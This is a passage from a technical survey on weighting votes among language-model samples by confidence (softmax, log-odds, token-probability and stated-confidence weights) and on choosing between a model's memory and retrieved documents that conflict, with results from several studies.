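Taubenfeld and colleagues used the softmax-weighted vote, with this formula for the weights:

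wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

The developer sets T, a positive number called the temperature. It is separate from the temperature that controls randomness when the model generates text. The denominator is the same for every sample, so it makes the weights add up to 1 without affecting which answer wins.

When T is very large, all the weights approach 1/K and the result is a majority vote. When T is close to zero, almost all the weight goes to the most confident sample, so its answer is chosen. For values in between, the result depends on both how many samples give each answer and how confident those samples are.

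### One vote under each rule

Suppose a model answers a question five times. Three samples give answer A, with confidences of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60, and two give answer B, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | A |
| Highest single confidence | 0.60 | 0.95 | B |
| Summed confidence | 1.75 | 1.85 | B |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.516 | 0.484 | A |
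| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.953 | B |

At T = 1, the sample with confidence 0.95 counts 1.4 times as much as one with 0.60, which is too little to overcome A's extra vote. At T = 0.1, it counts 33 times as much. The winner changes when T is about 0.84.

The relative weight of two samples depends on the ratio of their confidences when confidences are summed, and on the difference when softmax is used. This matters for models that rate nearly every answer highly. Suppose three samples for A are each rated 95 out of 100 and two for B are each rated 100. With summed confidence, A wins by 285 to 200, as it would in an unweighted vote. With softmax and T = 5, each rating of 100 counts 2.7 times as much as a 95, and B wins by 5.4 to 3. Whether B should win depends on whether the five-point difference helps predict which answer is correct, which a test of within-question discrimination can show.

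### The best weights in theory

Researchers who study group decisions worked out the best possible weights for a simpler problem. Several people choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. Each person i is right with a known probability pᵢ, and their errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982: no rule makes fewer errors than a vote in which each person has the weight

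wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

This weight is the *log-odds* of being right. It is 0 for someone who is right 50% of the time, 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. The formula uses a logarithm because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum.

In the example, A gets 0.41 + 0.20 + 0.41 = 1.01 (summed before rounding) and B gets 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14. The difference of 4.13 corresponds to odds of about 62 to 1, or a 98% chance, that B is right.

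That figure is far too high if the five samples come from one model. *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with radiologists who all diagnose a patient from the same x-ray. A misleading image misleads all of them, and in the worst case the group's opinion is worth no more than one person's.

Samples from one model are like those radiologists. Each is drawn at random, but they all come from the same training. If the model has wrongly learned that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, most samples will repeat the mistake. If five samples agree at 90% confidence, the formula gives odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. But if all five repeat a single belief, the real odds may be close to the 9 to 1 from the first sample alone.

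Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, drawing eight samples per problem on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% on competition mathematics and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so voting had fewer problems left to fix.

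Log-odds weights also need accurate probabilities. A stated confidence of 100% gives an infinite weight, so one such sample would decide the vote. When the estimates of p rest on very few observations, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight p − ½ instead, which stays finite. For samples from one model, a softmax with a tuned temperature is more practical, because the developer fits the temperature to actual vote results.

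### What weighting gained in 2025

To measure the gain from weighting, Taubenfeld and colleagues reused the nine open models (2 to 123 billion parameters) and the 30 answers per question from their test of within-question discrimination. The roughly 17,000 questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and Big-Bench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). They repeatedly drew 5 or 10 of the answers to each question, held a softmax-weighted vote, and calculated how many samples a plain majority vote needed to match its accuracy.

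| Confidence signal | Plain votes matched by 5 samples | Plain votes matched by 10 samples | Accuracy gain, 5 samples | Accuracy gain, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Response probability | 6.5 | 14.6 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Yes/no self-rating | 6.1 | 11.1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The accuracy gains are relative increases over a plain vote with the same number of samples. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the rating's gain of 0.4% to 0.8% is only a quarter to half of a percentage point, which few users would notice. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval with ten samples, pooled over all the results, was 0.40% to 0.51%.

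The savings in samples look larger than the gains in accuracy because a plain vote improves slowly after the first few samples, so it needs several more to match even a tiny gain. With ten samples, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy most on MATH, by 2.0%, and a plain vote needed 15.2 samples to match it. On GSM8K, weighting raised accuracy by only 0.6%, but a plain vote needed 21.2 samples to match it. Weighting therefore mainly benefits developers who want to draw fewer samples, and adds little accuracy for those who will draw ten anyway.

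The rating from 0 to 100 was also uneven. Ten weighted samples matched 17.0 plain ones on Big-Bench-Hard but only 11.3 on MATH.

Returning the answer from the sample with the highest P(True) lowered accuracy compared with a plain vote, by 1.9% with five samples and 4.5% with ten. Extra samples probably hurt because they give more wrong answers a chance to receive an unusually high score. Using the softmax-weighted vote only to break ties raised accuracy over a plain vote by 1.3% with five samples and 0.7% with ten, more than half of what the full weighted vote gained.

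Weighting by P(True) helped almost every model on almost every benchmark, and the benefit showed no steady trend with model size. In all three model families, the middle-sized model (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 22B) had the highest average within-question discrimination, but three families are too few to establish a rule. Within-question discrimination measures how well the confidence ranks answers to the same question, not how many samples the weighting saves.

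To see what the confidence reflected, two doctoral students read 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions without knowing the model's confidence or the right answer. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Unfinished calculations appeared in 22% of low-confidence responses and 2% of high-confidence ones. Wavering between several plausible answers was about equally common in both groups. Confidence may therefore be most useful when bad answers contain visible mistakes, and less useful when a model confidently recalls a false fact.

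### Setting the temperature

A badly chosen temperature can make a weighted vote worse than an unweighted one. The table compares three ways of using the same confidences by how many unweighted samples it took to match ten weighted ones.

| Weighting | P(True) | Response probability | Rating from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed confidence | 14.8 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
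| Softmax, tuned T | 18.6 | 14.6 | 14.4 |

The rating did worst at T = 1 because of its scale. Each extra point multiplies a sample's weight by 2.7, so a rating of 95 counts 148 times as much as a 90, and the most confident sample's answer nearly always wins. With 30 samples, this lowered accuracy by 2.6% compared with a plain vote. P(True) has the opposite problem because it lies between 0 and 1. At T = 1, no sample can count more than 2.7 times as much as another, so the result is close to a simple sum.

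Taubenfeld and colleagues chose one temperature for each combination of model and signal, trying values from 0.0001 to 10,000 on a tenth of the questions. A developer can do the same with some labelled questions and measure the gain on others. Without labelled questions, summing the confidences is safer than guessing a temperature.

### Later tests of weighted voting

Althoubi also tried to improve on the plain vote, testing seven weighting methods with eight models or model settings on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, only five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

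This conflicts less with the 2025 results than it appears to. Althoubi's benchmarks had between 83 and 500 problems each, too few to reliably detect a gain of half a percent. On the 500-problem set, the average improvement was 0.15 percentage points, similar to the rating's gain in 2025. Althoubi also did not test a stated rating from 0 to 100. Both results suggest that weighting changes few answers and that a developer needs thousands of questions to measure its effect.

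Stated confidence did better in a small test. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 samples per question from gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. It weighted the votes either by three confidence labels, worth 3, 2 and 1, or by a confidence score from 0 to 10. Both methods beat a plain vote, and the numeric score did best. However, the plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so part of the gain may have come from the different prompt. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a weighted vote of 16 samples from a model trained to state its confidence raised accuracy on trivia questions from 78.6% to 79.1%.

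Weights have to overcome cases where the most common answer is wrong. If each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, an unweighted vote over many samples is almost always wrong. Bahuguna (2026) found in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* that majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B.

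### Stated confidence as a weight for search agents

A search agent issues queries and reads pages over many steps before it answers. Runs on the same question may find different pages and reach different answers, so voting is a natural way to combine them. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four search benchmarks, with eight runs per question. After each run, they asked the model, in a separate request, to rate its confidence in the answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. They then used these numbers as voting weights.

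Two other weights served as comparisons. DeepConf uses token probabilities to measure how strongly the model favours particular tokens as it writes, averages this over stretches of 1,024 tokens, and keeps the lowest average. Document overlap, which does not use the model's confidence, is the share of words in the final answer's text that also appear in the best-matching document from that run. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models.

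| Benchmark | Plain vote | DeepConf | Stated confidence | Document overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (fixed set of documents) | 70.4 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 73.8 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 80.6 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| BrowseComp (open web) | 49.6 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| FRAMES (facts from several articles) | 87.2 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 88.5 |

Weighting votes by stated confidence did better than the plain vote in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in six and the same in two. It did better with all five models on BrowseComp, where single runs were right between 23% and 58% of the time. It did not help on FRAMES, where the plain vote was already right 87% of the time. Some losses were substantial, such as 5.8 points for Tongyi-DeepResearch on GAIA and 4.0 points for Kimi-K2.5 on FRAMES. Most combinations had at most 150 questions, so a gap of one or two points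 may be chance, but the gains on BrowseComp are too consistent to dismiss.

DeepConf did less well partly because agents copy from the documents they retrieve. In the runs the researchers examined most closely, the typical run took 93% of its content words from those documents. Copying inflates token probabilities here, as it does for context answers, so runs on the same question received similar scores. Stated confidence isn't computed directly from those probabilities, although the model still states it after reading the same documents.

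Document overlap did best overall because it mostly measured whether a run had found the right pages. Rare names and numbers contributed far more to the overlap score than common words. The score doesn't measure whether those pages are accurate. If an agent found a web page that wrongly says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 and repeated it closely, that answer would get a high weight.

Using stated confidence together with document overlap beat using overlap alone in 9 of the 20 combinations. Kook and colleagues weighted the two signals based on accuracy on the same questions, so the benefit will probably be smaller on new ones.

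### Weights from token probabilities

Outside search, weights based on token probabilities have had mixed results too. In *Compare to Correct*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 32 samples per problem from Qwen3 models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DeepConf weights raised accuracy by less than one point on three mathematics competitions and on GPQA Diamond. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they raised it from 44.6% to 49.1%. Weighting votes by self-certainty, another token-based score, reached 51.8% there, and choosing the sample with the highest self-certainty reached 52.4%. Voting probably helps little on LiveCodeBench because separately written programs seldom match.

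Hua and colleagues also proposed a rule based on comparing pairs. For each pair of answers, the program compares every sample behind one with every sample behind the other and records how often each side has the higher confidence. In the five-sample example, both samples for B have higher confidence than all three for A, so B gets an advantage of +1 and A gets −1. The program multiplies each answer's votes by exp(advantage). A's total is 3 × e⁻¹ = 1.1 and B's is 2 × e = 5.4, so B wins. This adjustment raised accuracy by about 2% on average compared with the unadjusted votes. It uses only the order of the confidences, so it might suit stated ratings that cluster near the top of the scale, but the researchers tested it only with token-based scores and a separate scoring model.

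After a long chain of reasoning, the probability of the answer itself can be almost useless as a weight, because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it. Bahuguna found that even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the model gave that answer a typical margin of at least 20 nats, a probability ratio of several hundred million. In Althoubi's combined score for Qwen3 8B, a higher answer probability counted in an answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

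Developers who run their own models can instead train a small classifier on the model's internal activity and use it to pick a response. In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) found that picking one response by token-based confidence was often little better than picking at random. Their classifier, typically trained on a few hundred problems with known answers, was up to nine points more accurate than the best token-based score.

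### Votes among different models

Different models make more varied mistakes than repeated samples from one model, so their votes should come closer to the independence that log-odds weights require. Their stated confidences are harder to compare, though, because 95% from one model may correspond to the same accuracy as 80% from another.

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early attempt that combined ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, all now long out of date. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence, then read the others' responses and revised its own for up to three rounds. If the models still disagreed, the program took a weighted vote. It passed each stated confidence pᵢ through a fixed function f that reduced overconfident values, then chose the answer with the largest sum of f(pᵢ).

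With three voters, confidence matters little without such a function. When every model states more than 50%, two models that agree always outweigh the third, because their confidences add up to more than 100%. If f instead turned 100% into 1.0 and 80% into 0.4 (invented values), one model at 100% would beat two at 80%, by 1.0 to 0.8. The system used the same function for all seven benchmarks. The function did only slightly better than raw confidence or an unweighted vote, and most tests used 100 questions per benchmark, so the advantage is uncertain. Using different models contributed much more to the system's accuracy.

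A developer can instead weight each model by its overall reliability. With two options and independent errors, a model that is right 80% of the time has a log-odds weight of 1.39, enough to outvote three models that are right 60% of the time, whose weights add up to 1.22. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimated reliability without any labelled questions. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, rates each model by how well it agrees with them, uses those ratings to improve the guess, and repeats. This weighting raised the accuracy of a vote that already used each model's full spread of answers by 5.5 points, to 76.9%. That was 2.0 points above the best single model and about as good as weights fitted to labelled answers.

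The combined confidence averaged 99.1%, but only 76.9% of the chosen answers were right. The models shared wrong answers more often than independent voters would, so multiplying their odds counted some evidence more than once. Adjusting for these shared errors slightly lowered accuracy. A developer can still use such a vote to pick an answer, but should recalibrate its confidence on labelled questions before showing it to users or using it to decide when to abstain.

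## Which approach works for which model size and reasoning ability

The 2024 comparison suggests letting strong models choose the final answer and using fixed rules for small ones. Later tests support only part of this guideline. The outcome also depends on which confidence signal the rule uses, how much the model already knows, and which model family it belongs to.

### The 2024 scores

The table shows the situated faithfulness scores that Huang and colleagues reported, as percentages averaged over the six question sets. Each model's highest possible score depends on how much it knows, so the figures in brackets show what share of the gap between the plain prompt's score and that maximum each method closed.

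| Model | Document in the prompt, no rule | Best rule | Best self-guided procedure | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0 | 58.7 (34%) | 55.7 (21%) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7 | 66.9 (55%) | 69.5 (64%) | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 74.3 (65%) | 78.1 (77%) | 85.4 |

The internal threshold was the best rule for all three models. GPT-4o's self-guided score is its plain-prompt score plus the reported gain of 24.2 points.

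With the plain prompt, the three models did about equally badly. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 15% when the prompt contained a wrong document. Its greater knowledge helped only when the prompt warned about the document or a rule was applied. Both rules and self-guided selection then produced larger gains with stronger models, though the gains from self-guided selection grew faster.

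The gains are smaller when compared with a program that ignores every document, which would have scored 70.8% with GPT-4o. The best rule scored 3.5 points higher than that, and self-guided selection scored 7.3 points higher. Tuning the cut-off on labelled questions raised the rule's score to 75.6% for GPT-4o and 67.8% for GPT-4o mini, which narrowed the gap between the two approaches.

Some of these gaps are close to the sampling error. Each average covers 1,676 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about 2 points. Two methods tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same ones, so the margin for the gap between them is probably 2 to 3 points. GPT-4o's gap of 3.8 points is larger than that, but the gaps for Llama-3-8B (3.0 points) and GPT-4o mini (2.6 points) are about the same size as the margin.

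### Why the rule won with the small model

The rule's lead with Llama-3-8B came from two of the six question sets.

| Question set | Correct from memory | Internal threshold | Implicit self-guided selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 77.3 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 73.8 | 56.7 |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 58.5 | 63.9 |
| NaturalQA | 42.7 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| ClashEval | 19.3 | 44.7 | 47.4 |

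On RedditQA and TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most of the questions correctly, the rule led by 12 and 17 points, gaps too large to be chance. It mainly stopped the model from abandoning correct answers it already had. On the other four sets, self-guided selection led by about 3 points on average, although several of its scores are close to the 50% that a program would get by following every document.

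The winning rule also used token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. The table below compares self-guided selection with the better of the two verbalised-confidence rules (the internal judge and the context judge).

| Model | Best rule using verbalised confidence | Best self-guided procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 78.1 |

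Self-guided selection was ahead with every model, though its lead with Llama-3-8B is within the margin of error. The 2024 results therefore show that a small model's token probabilities can contain information that the model fails to use when it reads a document and chooses for itself, not that small models need rules in general. When only text is available, sample agreement is another way to get that information, since it matched token probability once the researchers tuned the cut-off.

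### A retest on fact-checking

The same methods ranked differently on fact-checking in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, June 2026). Models decided whether to support or refute each claim, once with correct evidence and once with incorrect evidence, and the overall score is the average of the two accuracies. GPT-4o produced the incorrect evidence by swapping names, dates and places or by writing text that contradicted the truth.

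The table shows the overall scores in percent. The last column is a new rule that the researchers proposed.

| Model | Best 2024 rule | Implicit self-guided | Explicit self-guided | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9 | 18.4 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5 | 53.9 | 21.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.1 | 52.7 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Phi-4 | 59.6 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.1 | 55.2 | 35.6 | 62.1 |
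| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 36.7 | 14.6 | 57.1 |

One of the 2024 rules beat both self-guided procedures with five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, where explicit self-guided selection led by 9 points. The rule led by 7.5 points with Qwen3-32B but by only 2.9 with the much smaller Llama-3-8B. With GPT-4o mini, which had done better with self-guided selection in 2024, the rule led by 1.9 points, which could be chance.

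The best rule also changed. For four of the models it was the context judge, which had done poorly with Llama-3-8B in 2024. The internal threshold, the best rule for GPT-4o mini in 2024, was the worst here, at 48.0%. The task may explain some of this, since deciding whether a piece of evidence is true is close to what a fact-checker does. The comparison is also incomplete, because the rules based on token probabilities ran only on GPT-4o mini, Phi-4 and Mistral-7B.

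### A rule based on stability

The stability rule asks whether the evidence makes the model's answers more or less consistent. The program asks about the claim five times without the evidence and five times with it, and records the probability of "True" each time. It then computes the instability of each group:

S = H(average p) − average of H(p)

H is the binary entropy, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and has a maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. If every sample gives 0.9, S is 0. If half the samples give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is 0.5, and S is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

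The program subtracts the instability with evidence from the instability without it. If the result is at or below a cut-off, which the researchers set between −0.08 and −0.06, the program keeps the answer from memory. Otherwise it uses the answer given with the evidence. Because the cut-off is negative, the program keeps the answer from memory only when the evidence makes the answers clearly less stable.

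For a claim about trade agreements and jobs in Michigan, instability was 0.144 without evidence and 0.017 with it. The difference of 0.127 was above the cut-off, so the program chose the answer the model gave with the evidence, which was correct. For a claim about school arrests and graduation, false evidence raised instability from 0.001 to 0.224, so the program kept the model's original answer, which was also correct.

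This rule beat both self-guided procedures with every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it can fail when a convincing falsehood produces very stable answers. When the evidence was incorrect, the rule was right only 51% to 59% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Scores far below chance

Guessing between two labels should be right about half the time. Several scores are far lower, including 4.7% for the internal judge with Mistral-7B, 14.6% for explicit selection with Mistral-7B, 18.4% for implicit selection with Gemini and 21.4% for explicit selection with Qwen3-32B.

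Poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain Mistral-7B's low scores. Even without evidence, it was right on only 14.7% of claims, so reversing every verdict would have made it right about 85% of the time. The appendix does not explain the scores, but the implicit prompt printed there never names the two labels, and the explicit one asks only for a "final answer" on the last line. If the scoring software looked for "support" or "refute", it could have marked other wordings as wrong. In a separate check with ten sets of label words, the agreement statistics imply that Mistral-7B gave the same verdict to about 92% of the claims. Doing so would score very badly wherever that verdict was usually wrong.

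The Mistral-7B comparison is therefore no evidence for rules, especially since its best 2024 rule scored 50.5%. Gemini's result is also uncertain, since self-guided selection may have won partly because the rules malfunctioned. Gemini's context judge was right for 56% of claims with incorrect evidence but only 39% of those with correct evidence, and a working method should produce the reverse.

The table also lacks a baseline in which the model answers from memory. In a two-label task, a method that ignores the evidence gets the same score whether or not the evidence is correct. In an earlier part of the study, without evidence, Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7% of claims and GPT-4o mini on 63.5%. If the claims in the two parts were similar, answering from memory would have beaten every method in the table with both models. The claims may have differed, because the earlier part excluded any on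 which a model declined to answer.

### What changes with size

Sun and colleagues also tested how well models handle evidence in an ordinary prompt, with no rule and no warning. They measured two rates. The correction rate, C, is how often correct evidence fixes a wrong answer. The persistence rate, P, is how often the model keeps a right answer despite incorrect evidence. They combined them as:

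margin = C + P − 1

The margin is 0 both for a model that always follows the evidence (C = 1 and P = 0) and for one that always ignores it. A positive margin means that true evidence changes the model's answers more often than false evidence does.

In the Llama 3 family, the margin rose with size across the 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameter models. It was negative for the two smallest and reached 0.50 for the largest. Persistence fell between 3 and 8 billion parameters, then recovered at 70 billion, where correction also improved sharply. This supports the idea that larger models are better at weighing evidence themselves. However, the researchers did not test rules on the 70 billion parameter model, so the experiment does not show that it would do better without them.

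Model size is a poor guide to which approach works when comparing models from different families. The main results are sums of two margins, one for claims on which a model's repeated answers all agreed and one for the remaining claims.

| Model | Combined margin |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.52 |
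| Llama-3-8B | −0.66 |

GPT-4o mini did much worse than expected from its 2024 results. Qwen3-32B had the best accuracy without evidence but a negative margin. Its correction and persistence rates varied far more than those of the other models, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.24.

The effect of correct evidence also depended on whether a claim was about an event after the model's training. When Llama-3-8B was consistently wrong, correct evidence fixed its answer 95% of the time for these new events and 31% of the time for older claims. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, with 24% for new events and 43% for older claims. However, every claim about a new event was true, so a model that tends to answer "support" whenever it is given evidence could also get a high rate on them. A test built from old facts is not a reliable guide for a system that mostly answers questions about recent news.

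### Small models from two families

Zhu and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for small models. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over their five question sets. Of the three rules they tested, it includes only the raw comparison, which was usually the best.

| Model | Always document | Raw comparison | Implicit self-guided | Explicit self-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.3 | 52.9 | 47.8 | 33.2 |
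| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.6 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 54.5 | 59.1 | 45.1 |

The Llama models did better with the rule, and the Qwen models did better with implicit self-guided selection. When the best rule is compared with the best self-guided procedure for each question set, the rule did better in 8 of the 10 combinations of Llama model and question set, and self-guided selection did better in 9 of the 10 for Qwen. The two larger models are close in size, so choosing an approach by parameter count would have meant using the worse one for one of these models.

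ConflictBank inflates the rule's average lead with Llama-3.1-8B, which shrinks from 9 points to 1.5 without that question set. The model scored 29.3% on ConflictBank with the implicit procedure, although always following the document would have scored 69.4%. It answered correctly 40% of the time when only the document's answer was right, and 5% of the time when only its own answer was right. Trusting the wrong source would not easily produce both low figures, so the model may often have given neither answer.

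A model can also raise its overall accuracy on the conflict sets by trusting the documents, because they were right far more often than the model's memory. Zhu and colleagues therefore report a *macro faithfulness score*, which averages the accuracy on questions where only the document's answer is right and the accuracy on questions where only the model's own answer is right. With the implicit procedure on ConflictBank, Qwen2.5-3B mostly followed the documents. Its accuracy was 93% when only the document was right and 5% when only its memory was right, for a macro faithfulness score of 49%.

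By this measure, the raw comparison beat implicit selection on every question set with both Llama models and with Qwen2.5-3B. With Qwen2.5-7B, implicit selection did better on four of the five sets. This difference between the smaller and larger Qwen models fits the 2024 guideline better than the accuracy figures do. However, some of these scores are based on few questions. The percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA suggest that only about two dozen questions had a right document and a wrong answer from memory.

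Overall accuracy is a better measure than macro faithfulness if the retrieved documents are usually right and all errors are equally serious. Macro faithfulness is more useful if wrong documents are rare but can do serious harm, for example when someone might plant false pages for a search tool to find.

### Written reasoning can make small models worse

Zhu and colleagues found that explicit self-guided selection was less accurate than the implicit procedure in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set they tested. The average loss ranged from 7 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 15 for Qwen2.5-3B. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, where explicit selection was 4 points more accurate.

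In the fact-checking test, writing out the reasons lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 20 points and Phi-4's by 9, but raised GPT-4o mini's by nearly 7. The differences were smaller in 2024, when explicit reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 2 points on average and left GPT-4o mini's almost unchanged.

Part of the loss may come from formatting, if small models more often fail to end a long reply with only the answer. But the Daley example shows that a small model can also reason from a right answer to a wrong one. In either case, a developer who wants self-guided selection with a model of 8 billion parameters or fewer should start with the implicit procedure. The explicit one is worth the extra computation only if it does better on labelled questions, or if someone needs to read the reasons.

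### Whether reasoning improves the confidence signal

Reasoning could also make the stated confidence more accurate. This would help both approaches, since a fixed rule can use the number and a model choosing for itself can act on the same judgement.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, with similar models that do not. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers credited "slow thinking", such as trying another approach or going back to correct a step, and found that removing those passages made calibration worse. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt showed them how to think slowly, so special training was not necessary.

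Better calibration may not help a program choose between answers. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%. Its calibration error falls from 0.30 to 0.10, but the program still can't use confidence to choose because every answer has the same score. A developer would need to measure within-question discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question, with reasoning on and off.

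Reasoning could plausibly improve the ranking as well, because it can reveal the model's uncertainty. For example, a model might consider 1923, 1930 and 1932 before answering. Long reasoning before the rating can make stated confidence more useful even for simple factual questions, and a second model that reads only the reasoning can closely reproduce the original ratings. The stated confidence may therefore be little more than a summary of the alternatives in the reasoning. If so, reasoning helps when it raises real alternatives, but not when it argues at length for a single answer.

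But Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models are prone to giving confident, plausible answers that are wrong. Training for reasoning can also make small models less willing to answer "I don't know" on tests of factual knowledge. Models tend to state higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter, which is a problem if the reasoning is short because the model never questioned a false belief.

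Reasoning did not remove the commitment effect that Kumaran found. Althoubi found that it can also make wrong answers more alike, which makes agreement between samples a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. The evidence that reasoning improves calibration is fairly good, but the evidence that it improves answer selection is still mostly indirect.

### The newest models

Neither retest covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models Sun and colleagues compared are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, and the largest model Zhu and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters. The trend from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o suggests that newer models should be better at judging a document on their own, though Qwen3-32B shows that strong general ability does not guarantee this.

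Greater knowledge also changes how much any selection method can add. Suppose half the documents are right and the model answers a share m of the questions correctly from memory. The largest possible gain over the better of the two defaults, always memory and always document, is then:

(1 + m)/2 − max(m, 0.5)

This gain peaks at 25 points when the model can answer half the questions correctly from memory, and falls to 5 points when it can answer 90% or only 10% of them. For a recent model, choosing well therefore matters little for questions about famous facts, which it nearly always answers correctly, or last week's news, which it cannot answer without a document. Choosing well matters most for topics such as local history, product details or recently changed rules, where the model's answers from memory are right about half the time.

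A test on that kind of question has to be fairly large. With 200 questions, each paired with a right and a wrong document, a gap of less than about 8 points between the two approaches could be due to chance. Detecting a 3-point gap, like the one for Llama-3-8B in 2024, could take well over 1,000 questions.

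## Adjusting for unreliable documents and deciding when not to answer

Most tests of document conflicts use a fixed mix of right and wrong documents, often half and half, but the mix varies in real collections. A company's own product manuals may nearly always be right, while web pages about a breaking news story may often be wrong. The share of right documents affects which source a program should trust, and whether it should answer when both sources look doubtful.

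### Why the best rule depends on the documents

Pham and Tran scored each system by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither gains nor loses anything. Let π be the share of documents whose answer is right. Any rule that ignores π then has an average score of

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

S(1) is the rule's score when every document is right, and S(0) is its score when every document is wrong. The score varies linearly with π between those two values.

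With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, a plain prompt scored 70.5 with correct documents and −63.9 with incorrect ones. Astute RAG, a method that draws on the model's own knowledge before using the documents, scored 40.1 and −8.4. The plain prompt therefore scores higher only when more than about 65% of the documents are correct.

A developer who knows π can use whichever rule scores best for that value. The best attainable score therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines. This edge is a convex curve, so it lies below a straight line between its ends. A fixed rule's score can match the curve at some values of π but never exceed it.

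No fixed rule is best everywhere, with one possible exception. A rule that was unbeatable with both right and wrong documents would be unbeatable at every mix of the two. A perfect detector of false documents would be such a rule, but none of the methods Pham and Tran tested did well with both kinds.

The argument also assumes that only the share of right documents changes. If someone plants false pages that are unusually convincing, S(0) changes as well, and the old line no longer predicts the score.

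### Combining confidence with the share of right documents

When memory and the document disagree, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the document is the one that is right. Pham and Tran write the formula with logarithms, but it is easier to read as a product:

P(document right | E) / P(memory right | E) = (ρ_d / ρ_m) × (P(E | document right) / P(E | memory right))

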